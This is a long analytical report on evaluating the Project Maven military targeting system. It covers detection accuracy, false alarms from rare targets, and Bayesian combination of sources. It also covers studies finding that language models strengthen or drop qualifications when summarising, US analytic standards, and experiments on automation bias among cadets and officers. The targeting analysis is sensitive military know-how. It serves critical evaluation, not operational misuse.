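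The figures are more useful as history than as a measurement. They suggest that the software of that time was clearly worse than trained people and that it degraded in poor conditions, as one would expect from the public benchmarks. But "correctly identify" could mean recall, or the share of correct labels among tanks the detector had already found. Neither article gives the threshold, the number of images, the rate of false alarms or the time people took, even though speed is the software's main attraction.

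Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that a week after Maven's first combat trials on drone video, the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true if they use different measures. For example, a detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 100 other things has a recall of 80 per cent (the share of vehicles it finds) and a precision of 44 per cent (the share of its detections that are correct).

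Newer official statements are about aims and speed. NGA says one of Maven's objectives is accuracy that will "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no figure. Asked for a report card in an interview with The Cipher Brief, Whitworth said that the best way to judge a year was by how quickly the agency ran its models, and that delays had fallen by 80 per cent in one year. Bredenkamp told Congress in the agency's testimony, *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026), that the volume of incoming data would more than triple by 2032 and that Maven let analysts triage it rapidly.

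DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration* reported in September 2024 that two inspectors general had set out to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven and fielded it to the armed forces. The final report, the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, is classified, and so is its single recommendation. Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, so journalists cannot obtain the data that way either. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. Because the test results are secret, outsiders also lack the evidence to show that it made targeting less accurate.

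Public benchmarks cannot fill this gap. Maven's models may have learned from much larger collections of military vehicles, with finer images and several sensors, and could do far better than the published ones. But the military uses Maven against opponents who use camouflage and decoys, while the civilian vehicles in ATRNet-STAR were neither camouflaged nor mixed with decoys. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate concerns different software, and he gave no test data. The benchmarks are more useful for identifying the kinds of failure an evaluator should look for, such as reliance on the background, than for estimating how often Maven fails.

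### Why rare targets produce many false alarms

Military targets are small and rare in satellite imagery. Whitworth estimated that an object of interest takes up about 0.02 per cent of the field of view. A detector that searches wide areas therefore has the same problem as the one in the invented water depot example, where most marks were false, but on a much larger scale.

Suppose a region contains 100,000 vehicles and similar objects, of which 500 are launchers. A detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other objects as launchers.

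- It finds 450 of the 500 launchers and misses 50.
- It also marks 995 of the 99,500 other objects.
- Of its 1,445 detections, 450 are correct, which is a precision of 31 per cent.

A supplier could truthfully call this detector 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies all but 1,045 of the 100,000 objects correctly. Yet about two-thirds of the objects it flags as launchers are something else.

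A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more launchers. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and recall to 70 per cent, the detector would mark 350 launchers and about 100 other objects. Precision would rise to 78 per cent, and 150 launchers would go unmarked. A force may therefore prefer to keep the lower threshold and look for other evidence on each detection.

### When a second source helps

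Bayes' rule gives the effect of further evidence on the probability that a detected object is a launcher. It is easiest to apply to odds, which here are 450 correct detections to 995 false ones, or about 0.45 to 1. The rule multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the object is a launcher divided by its probability if the object is something else.

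If radio monitors pick up a launcher's signals at 80 per cent of real launchers and mistakenly report them at 4 per cent of other objects, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. Multiplying the earlier odds of 0.45 by 20 gives odds of about 9 to 1, so a detection with a matching radio report has a 90 per cent chance of being right. Counting cases gives the same answer. Matching radio reports accompany 360 of the 450 correct detections and about 40 of the 995 false ones, so 360 of about 400 supported detections, or 90 per cent, are correct.

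The calculation is valid only if the two sources make mistakes independently. Whatever led the detector to mark a crane lorry as a launcher must not also make a false radio report more likely. Errors from radio signals and radar images are probably close to independent, unless the enemy has put a transmitter on a decoy.

If a written report replaces the radio monitors, and its author took the word "launcher" from the detection itself, the report matches all 450 correct detections and all 995 false ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance that the object is a launcher stays at 31 per cent. An officer who mistook the report for independent evidence as strong as the radio data would believe the chance was 90 per cent.

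Most real cases fall between these two. Another detector trained on the same labelled images may confuse the same two vehicles. A model that describes the same picture in words may be misled by the same shadows and camouflage. If such a source had a likelihood ratio of 3 after allowing for the shared mistakes, it would raise the probability from 31 per cent to 58 per cent.

Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always looked for several overlapping sources that pointed to one identification. This is sound practice if the sources are separate, but a combined interface can make it hard to see whether they are. Three reports may describe a compound as a rocket base because they all relied on one target record. When the database links those reports to a new detection, the screen shows four items in agreement, although the reports add nothing to the record. A count of agreeing sources is almost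 meaningless without each item's provenance, meaning where its claim came from, when someone made it, and who or what has altered it since. The officer needs this information to apply Bayes' rule properly.

### Naming an object and establishing its status

All the scores above measure whether software named an object correctly. Whether a force may lawfully attack the object is a separate question, which depends largely on what it is, who is using it and for what purpose at the time. Whitworth said that targeting requires telling combatants from non-combatants. Computer vision can help with this only through what is visible from above.

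For some objects, a correct label is strong evidence of military use. A tank is built for war, although a detector would also correctly label a tank outside a museum. Lorries and buses are harder to judge because armies and civilians use the same models. Buildings are harder still, since a barracks and a school can have similar roofs and yards. Repeated images may help by showing, for example, children arriving each morning. Otherwise the evidence has to come from people on the ground, intercepted messages or current records. Even a perfect detector could not have corrected the reportedly outdated record behind the Minab strike.

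Better recognition can even hide the difference. Suppose the 450 correct detections in the earlier example were lorries of a type built to carry rockets, and the army had sold one in ten of them to building firms. The map would then show 45 civilian lorries, each labelled with the correct type and a high score. Raising recall to 100 per cent would add five more civilian lorries.

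## Tests of language models that write intelligence reports

Language models often change how certain a statement sounds when they summarise or reword it. Public tests from 2025 and 2026 found such changes in 2 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the text and the task. Most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. These tests used medical and scientific writing, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of error an intelligence summary may contain than to how often Maven's summaries contain them.

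### How a sound source becomes a wrong sentence

In an invented example, an imagery analyst writes, "Possible launcher, low confidence, image eight months old." A language model summarises everything held on the site as "possible launcher seen at the site in earlier imagery", which omits the confidence level and replaces the image's age with "earlier". A summary of the whole district shortens this to "possible launcher at site", and a one-page brief for a senior officer then reads "launcher at site". Each version looks like a reasonable shortening of the one before. But an officer would probably ask for a new image after reading the original note, and would see no reason to after reading only the brief.

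Generated text can go wrong in other ways too. The examples in this table are also invented.

| Error | What the sources contain | What the generated text states |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | A lorry beside a shed | A lorry beside a fuel store |
| Dropped qualification | "Possible launcher, low confidence" | A launcher |
| Lost date or source | One villager's account from March | "Reporting indicates military activity" |
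| Merged records | A barracks and a clinic with similar names in the same town | A barracks at the clinic's coordinates |
| Smoothed-over conflict | A report of rockets in a warehouse, and a later visit that found it empty | "The warehouse stores rockets" |
| Repeated false record | A database entry that lists a school as a barracks | "The building is a barracks" |

A reader with enough time can find most of these errors by comparing the text with its sources. The reader would not find the false record this way, because the sentence about the barracks matches the database exactly. For that, the reader would need evidence from outside the record, such as a new photograph or a report from someone in the town.

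### What US standards require of human analysts

US intelligence agencies have rules against several of these errors. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, the rules stem partly from the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used terms for confidence without explaining them. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress in 2004 to require evaluators to check whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly.

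The main rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies. Analysts who state a probability in words must choose the words from a fixed scale.

| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
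| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Possible" is not on the scale, so even the analyst's original note would fall short as finished analysis. The directive also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Under the directive, analysts must not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A compliant note might read: "There is a roughly even chance that the object is a launcher. Confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on one radar image from eight months ago."

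Analysts should also separate what a source reported from what they themselves assume, consider other explanations, and acknowledge significant evidence against their conclusion.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires numbered endnotes that identify each source and give its date. The endnotes should cite the most original source available. Doing so would expose the problem described earlier, in which several reports seem to agree because they all copied one record. If a source's information is much older than the source itself, the analyst must describe the gap. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of which sources support or contradict one another.

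These sourcing rules apply only to types of product that an agency has designated, and only after the agency has reviewed or validated the product and sent it to readers outside the agency. A paragraph that a language model generates on request for one officer has had no such review, so the rules probably don't apply to it. Even a designated product may go out without full sourcing during urgent military operations, as long as the agency reissues it with the sources within 30 days, by which time a strike could be over.

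### Tests of summaries and rewriting

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries widened a claim by dropping a limit on whom or what it covers, moving it from the past to the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation. All three changes could matter in a target folder. "Three of the eight sheds held vehicles" might become "the sheds hold vehicles", and a report that a launcher was in a yard in March might become a statement that it is there now.

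When Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarise 100 medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B made a claim broader than the abstract's in 71 per cent of its summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 48 per cent, DeepSeek in 29 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14 per cent. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies raised DeepSeek's rate to 67 per cent and ChatGPT-4o's to 61 per cent, while Claude's fell to 8 per cent. For full-length articles, the odds of a broadened claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by experts for a digest read by doctors. The newest models in the study were tested in March 2025. Studies from 2026 cover later models but measure changes in certainty, a related but different error.

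In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether language models preserve uncertainty when they rewrite hospital documents. Rule-based software marked 9,184 findings in 1,200 documents, along with the words that qualified them, as in "possible pneumonia". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b then summarised the documents for doctors or rewrote them for patients. Of the findings that remained, 38 to 45 per cent had become definite statements. When the models were instructed to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the figure was 24 to 40 per cent.

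Those percentages are approximate, because reviewers found that the software marked about 82 per cent of a sample correctly. About a third of the findings were also plain negatives, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which contain no doubt to preserve. Without special instructions, the models left out 45 to 67 per cent of the findings. Summaries have to leave things out, but if the model omits one of two conflicting reports, readers of the summary cannot see the conflict.

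In a separate test, Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly which of five levels of certainty a phrase expressed, and it answered correctly 78 per cent of the time. It could therefore recognise many of the qualifications that models lose when summarising. It was less accurate when ranking five findings by certainty, getting the order right in 48 per cent of cases. An officer who asks an agent to list detections from most to least certain is setting it much the same task.

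Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested larger and more recent models in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. The models reworded single sentences from radiology reports or rewrote scientific findings as newspaper sentences. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which.

| Model | Science to news: certainty changed (%) | Science to news: certainty increased (%) | Radiology: certainty changed (%) | Radiology: certainty increased (%) |
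|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 19.0 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 27.4 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 18.6 | 15.5 |

Overstatement is common but not universal. GPT-5.4 weakened scientific claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. Larger models were not always safer, since GPT-5.4-mini changed 11.1 per cent of the radiology sentences, a smaller share than the full GPT-5.4 did. The measurements depend on a model's judgement of tone, about which people often disagree. In a check with 129 people, GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human view better than the typical participant did.

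When smaller models rewrote whole radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2 to 5 per cent of the sentences compared. The figure was 38 to 45 per cent in *Possible or Definite?*, but that study counted only findings with a qualification or a negative attached, while the whole-report figure also includes sentences that had neither. Belem and colleagues have not yet validated their whole-document method against human judgements. An evaluator of Maven should report the qualified claims separately, because a low average over all sentences could hide the loss of many warnings.

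Adjusting the model's instructions or settings helps only to a degree. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of changed news sentences from 64 to 42 per cent. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average looks accurate even though many individual sentences are still wrong. The two studies had different results for temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer widened claims, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty, so a force would have to test the setting on its own reports.

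*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese medical videos and found that they mainly removed conversational hedges and kept more of the formal ones. Summaries of military chat messages could omit doubt in the same way, since the only sign of it may be an informal phrase such as "looks like a launcher to me".

### How small losses accumulate

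Suppose a model writes three successive summaries, each based on the last, and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a given qualification each time. If the losses are independent, the qualification has a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of surviving all three summaries. The launcher note has three qualifications: "possible", "low confidence" and the image's age. If the model also loses each of these independently of the others, there is a 39 per cent chance that all three reach the final reader.

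Successive rewrites may not remove qualifications independently. Belem and colleagues had models reword sentences five times in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. If each rewrite had independently carried a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the figure after five would have been 67 per cent. On scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite and the rate then levelled off. Perhaps the qualifications most easily lost go first, and the rest are worded in ways that survive rewriting.

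The simplest remedy is to base each summary on the analyst's original note, so that a qualification can be lost at one step instead of three. Software could also display the image's date, the confidence level and the "machine-generated" label beside the generated sentence.

### Words of probability

A model that keeps a qualification may still choose a word that means something different to its reader. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate 11 expressions of likelihood from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. The largest difference between models and people was on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree widely with each other about this word, which is a good reason to keep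 it out of intelligence reports.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and later asked the same model to turn the phrase back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. GPT-5.4 nano, a small and fast model, was off by 27 points, which is worse than the average error of 25 from answering 50 every time.

Even in the better results, the errors can be large enough to move a probability into a different category on the ODNI scale. An error of 5 points turns 53 per cent, a "roughly even chance", into 58 per cent, which is "likely". Ordinary software could avoid this by looking up the term for each number in the directive's table, but only if the number is a real probability. A detector's score of 0.78 would come out as "likely", yet at the water depot in the earlier example only 14 per cent of the launcher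 detections were right, which is "very unlikely" on the scale.

Language models seem to be worse at expressing confidence in a prediction than at expressing how likely an event is. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of simulated predictions. For each set, the models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrases when given the same numbers again, but their phrases often did not follow the order of the numbers. A weaker prediction could get stronger wording, and this happened more with certainty than with likelihood.

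Supplying the correct summary statistics made the models less sensitive to the subject, such as floods or restaurants, but did not solve the problem. Seven of the nine models were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and most had 8 billion or fewer. The overall result may therefore understate how well GPT-5.4, the largest commercial model in the test, performs. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that current models are not yet reliable for this task without further training or checks.

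Context can also affect how a model reads an analyst's words. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work in which models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanied a statement they already treated as true. Similarly, a model might read "possible launcher" as stronger evidence when the target record calls the place a rocket base than when it calls it a water depot, even though the analyst meant the same thing in both cases.

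### Descriptions of satellite and radar images

All the studies above gave the models text, but a vision-language model also accepts pictures. It converts patches of the image into numbers, processes them together with the user's question, and generates a description piece by piece, with each piece depending on both the image and the text so far. When describing a walled yard full of lorries, the model may therefore mention a guard post that is not in the picture, because guard posts are common in descriptions of such yards. Researchers call this object hallucination.

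A report may include the sentence "two launchers are parked near the northern wall" without a box showing an analyst where to look. Requiring the software to mark every object named in the text would solve this, but a misplaced mark could still make a false sentence more believable.

Evaluators can score descriptions for precision and recall, as they do detections. A thorough test would also include leading questions, such as "Where is the launcher?" about an image with no launcher in it. An officer looking for a launcher is likely to ask that, and a model that tends to answer as if the launcher were there would do worse than its score on neutral questions suggests.

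A model that describes ordinary photographs well may still describe radar images poorly, because it would also have to handle shadows and layover. A test of descriptions should vary the terrain and the viewing angle, as the detector tests did.

### Citations and the search for contradictions

The main argument for using language models is that Maven processes far more documents each day than any staff could read, and an imperfect summary may be better than none. Human writers also distort what they summarise. Belem and colleagues applied their measure to real news sentences about the same scientific findings and found that certainty differed from the original in 24 per cent of them, against 44 to 75 per cent for the models they tested. The comparison was not controlled, since the journalists may have had further information and other aims.

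A user could also ask a model to search for documents that conflict with each claim in a target record, instead of asking it to write a smooth account. If the record describes a rocket unit's compound, the search might turn up a later letter from a water company at the same address. Few officers would have time to look for that letter by hand.

The number of false warnings depends heavily on how the user sets up the search. If a folder holds 200 documents and the model compares every document with every other, it checks 19,900 pairs. If 10 pairs really conflict, and the model finds 9 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it produces about 208 warnings, of which 4 per cent are real. Comparing each document only with the target record takes 200 comparisons and produces about two false warnings at the same error rate. This narrower search would miss conflicts between the other documents,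 but a person could realistically check all its results.

This kind of search finds only what someone has written down. *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that models summarising research may not account for publication bias, which arises because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Intelligence files could have a similar gap if people record each sighting of a launcher in a yard but seldom record finding the yard empty. A model could then read the whole file, find no contradictions, and report consistent evidence of launchers.

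Systems that retrieve documents can attach citations to each sentence they generate, which makes checking much faster. But the cited document may not support the sentence, or it may be a later report that copied the original, which would not meet ODNI's rule on original sources. The cited record may also be false, and citing it accurately does not correct the error.

The closest public evidence on complete reports comes from open-source and cyber intelligence, where analysts also combine fragmentary reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed research in this field against a standard that required traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreements between sources, and a human check for errors. None of the studies it covered showed a language-model system meeting all four requirements.

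One of those studies tested models on three stages of an analyst's work, which were sorting incoming material, searching more deeply, and writing a final report. The models could produce structured drafts in the first two stages, but for complex cases none wrote a final report that analysts would accept. They had trouble telling apart attackers who used overlapping methods, which resembles the merged-records error in the table above. They also did poorly at conveying how confident a reader should be.

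*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested how well models extract facts such as the attacker's name and the campaign's start date from threat reports. It warns that tests on short reports overestimate what models can do with full-length ones. The sentence-level results above may likewise be too optimistic for target folders, which can hold hundreds of pages.

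### How far the results apply to classified reporting

Radiology is probably a closer match to target intelligence than science news is, because a radiologist's sentence describes one patient, just as an imagery note describes one compound. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have changed radiology sentences less often because they had no prior information about the patient. A scientific finding resembles general claims in the training data, so a model may shift it towards their more confident wording. If that explanation is right, a model would be less likely to change a note about a particular lorry than a general statement such as "this brigade usually hides its launchers in farm buildings".

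Military systems could perform better than the public tests suggest, because many intelligence entries have fixed fields for dates and scores, and developers can refine their prompts for one narrow task. But abbreviations, translated messages and sources who intend to deceive could make them perform worse.

The tested models also differ from those in Maven, which was probably using OpenAI and xAI models by October 2026. The newest OpenAI model in these studies, GPT-5.5, was tested only on probability words. None of the studies described here as testing specific models from 2025 or 2026 lists xAI's Grok.

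An intelligence agency could measure how much of this information is lost by having its current model summarise a sample of the many reports it already holds that use the ODNI scale. Ordinary software could then count how many of the permitted terms, confidence levels and dates remain in the summaries. People would still have to check the cases where the model had reworded a qualification instead of dropping it. Repeating the test after each change of model would show whether a newer or faster model was also more faithful to the original reports.

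## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

In recent experiments, military participants were more cautious about machine advice than much of the legal literature assumes. Cadets in an American study followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, and Israeli personnel trusted a machine less than they trusted a human analyst. But in some of these experiments, participants could check the machine's answer against what they saw themselves. An officer reading a generated summary often can't do that without opening other files.

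### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. It also includes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst never looks at an image because the detector marked nothing in it. Rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it is called algorithm aversion.

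*From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of people making predictions with AI help, measures two kinds of error separately. Overreliance is the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person agrees with, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that the person disagrees with. An overall accuracy score combines the two and can hide overreliance.

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones lets 10 through, while one who catches 30 per cent lets 35 through. The table also includes invented figures for how many correct recommendations each reviewer rejects by mistake.

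| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations let through | Right recommendations rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Catches 30% of the wrong ones | 35 | 10 | 95.5% |
| Catches 80% of the wrong ones | 10 | 60 | 93.0% |

Of the 1,000 recommendations, 950 are right, so a reviewer who approves everything scores 95 per cent without checking anything. The most careful reviewer has the lowest score, because each right recommendation they reject counts as a mistake. An evaluator therefore needs to know which recommendations were wrong, in order to calculate the share of them that each reviewer caught.

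The difference in how many wrong targets these reviewers approve grows with the number of targets. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a hypothetical AI system that generates fifty targets a day. At that rate, and with the same share of errors, the 30 per cent reviewer would approve 25 more wrong targets than the 80 per cent reviewer every 20 days.

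### An aircraft test in nine countries

The largest experiment on this question in a military setting (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) surveyed about 1,000 adults from the general public in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the UK and the US. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In eight of the nine conditions, after answering, they received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice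 was right, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

With other factors held at their averages, the probability that people changed their answer after AI advice rose from 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI to a peak of 25 per cent for those in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right.

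Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If so, a short introduction to an AI tool could make an officer more likely to defer to it. But the experiment compared different people at one time and did not train anyone. The upper end of the curve also depends on few participants, since three quarters of the whole sample scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1.

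These percentages include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean better judgement. The share of improvements among the changes that affected accuracy is more informative. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share was about half for those with a low AI background and nearly 70 per cent for those with the strongest.

### West Point cadets

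Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

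Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both rates look low because the denominator includes trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians when they looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

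A wrong recommendation could also pass the check if the cadet had already misidentified the aircraft in the same way, because the cadet then had no reason to reconsider. In a targeting cell that recommendation would still go forward, although this is not automation bias, because the machine did not cause the mistake. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If their first answers in the main test were about as good, roughly 23 per cent of the wrong recommendations would have matched a cadet's own mistake. Another 8 per cent changed a cadet's mind, so about three in ten wrong recommendations would have passed the check. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

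Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that people were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. This comparison is doubtful because they count advice as rejected whenever the participant's answer stays the same. They write that they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their total of 516 cadet trials suggests otherwise. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 trials would have included AI advice of any kind. The 44.4 per cent therefore probably includes many trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and kept it.

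Rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias may come from their training, but the study cannot establish this. The cadets also did better at the task than the civilians, who got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference in automation bias remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores. But the civilian survey was done in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and only some of the civilians were American.

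The test may also have made errors unusually easy to catch, because about half of the AI's advice was wrong. A useful targeting system would be right far more often. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully. The cadets may therefore have done better in the test than they would after months with a reliable system.

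### Decisions to strike or shoot

The largest of the recent military experiments tested strike decisions. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close copy of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

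Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns against relying too heavily on one study.

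The result challenges the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but it doesn't show that they catch more of the machine's errors. Suppose officers approve 70 of 100 proposals from human analysts and 60 of 100 from a machine, and ten proposals in each set are wrong. The officers could have approved all ten wrong proposals in both sets. To measure automation bias directly, an experiment would need to include wrong recommendations that participants could recognise as wrong. The comparison also uses trust in human analysts as its baseline, and officers may trust those analysts too much.

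A smaller Australian experiment did include wrong machine output. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested 81 trainee officers from all three services. Each trainee acted as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, possibly carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone. Trainees fired by clicking a mouse, and their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

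Some clips had boxes and labels imitating the output of computer vision, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones made a detectable difference to the decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight. With 81 people making 972 decisions, the study could have missed a small effect.

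The Australian trainees could see the object in the stranger's hand, and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Maven's users may have much less to check a recommendation against. A radar image of a lorry means little to someone untrained in reading such images, and the screen shows a summary of thirty reports instead of the reports themselves. People probably rely more on the machine when they have no independent view of the object, but these experiments did not test that.

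The stakes were also low. The cadets received a few bonus points for taking part, and the Australian "targets" were actors on film. Participants worked through short scenarios, whereas a targeting team has a long queue, a lawyer, a commander waiting for an answer, and sometimes friendly troops under fire. These pressures could make people more careful or more hurried. Neither the aircraft test nor the Australian one combined sensor detections with text from a language model, or tested whether people notice an object the machine missed. The experiments therefore cannot show how carefully US staff checked the target record before the Minab strike.

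### Bare labels, written explanations and visible evidence

A written explanation can make an error easier to find by directing the reviewer to the evidence. It can also make a recommendation seem better supported without giving the reviewer anything to check. The invented launcher from earlier in the report could appear on screen in three ways:

- Bare recommendation: "Missile launcher, score 0.78."
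- Recommendation with an explanation: "This is probably a missile launcher. Its shape and position fit a rocket unit's storage site, and recent reporting describes movement in the area."
- Recommendation with its evidence: the radar image, the score, a target record marked "last updated 2017", and the report, with the name of the district highlighted.

The explanation reads well but omits two problems, the record's age and the report's wide scope. The version with evidence shows both, though it takes longer to read.

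*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that the fluency and potential persuasiveness of generated language could worsen automation bias. An article in the CIA's in-house journal (2026) similarly warns that intelligence analysts with heavy workloads or little time may accept AI-generated content uncritically. Both warnings are plausible, but they are arguments, not experimental results from targeting work.

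*From Text to Trust* tested whether a language model's analysis changes how people use an AI model's recommendations. Participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime, with the help of a recommendation. Some also read the analysis, either in stages or all at once. Compared with the recommendation alone, neither format significantly changed participants' accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. This is some evidence against the views that fluent text always makes people more gullible or that it makes them better reviewers. The participants had no photograph or original document that could prove a prediction wrong, so the result may not apply to explanations that direct people to such evidence.

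Other studies are more favourable. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) and *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) both found benefits, as their titles report. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* states that explanations made participants less averse to the system and led them to consider its recommendations more thoughtfully. In that experiment, however, the added detail closed a gap in approval rates, which is an improvement if the extra strikes that officers approve are justified, but dangerous if the explanation is persuasive but wrong.

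The most likely reason for the mixed findings is that "explanation" covers very different things. Some explanations mark the part of an image that led to a label, so the reviewer can look at it again. Others are paragraphs arguing for the label, and finding the weakness in the argument can take longer than checking the image. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, supports this distinction. It found that the most effective designs encouraged people to verify the machine's output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

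None of these experiments compared all three versions in a targeting task. Researchers could do this simply by giving officers the same recommendations in each format, including some with errors that the evidence reveals, and recording how many errors they catch and how long they take. They should also record whether each officer opened the image and the target record. A study listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) argues that such traces of behaviour can expose overreliance that final results miss. An officer who approves a correct recommendation without opening anything gets the right result, but the same habit will let a wrong recommendation through.

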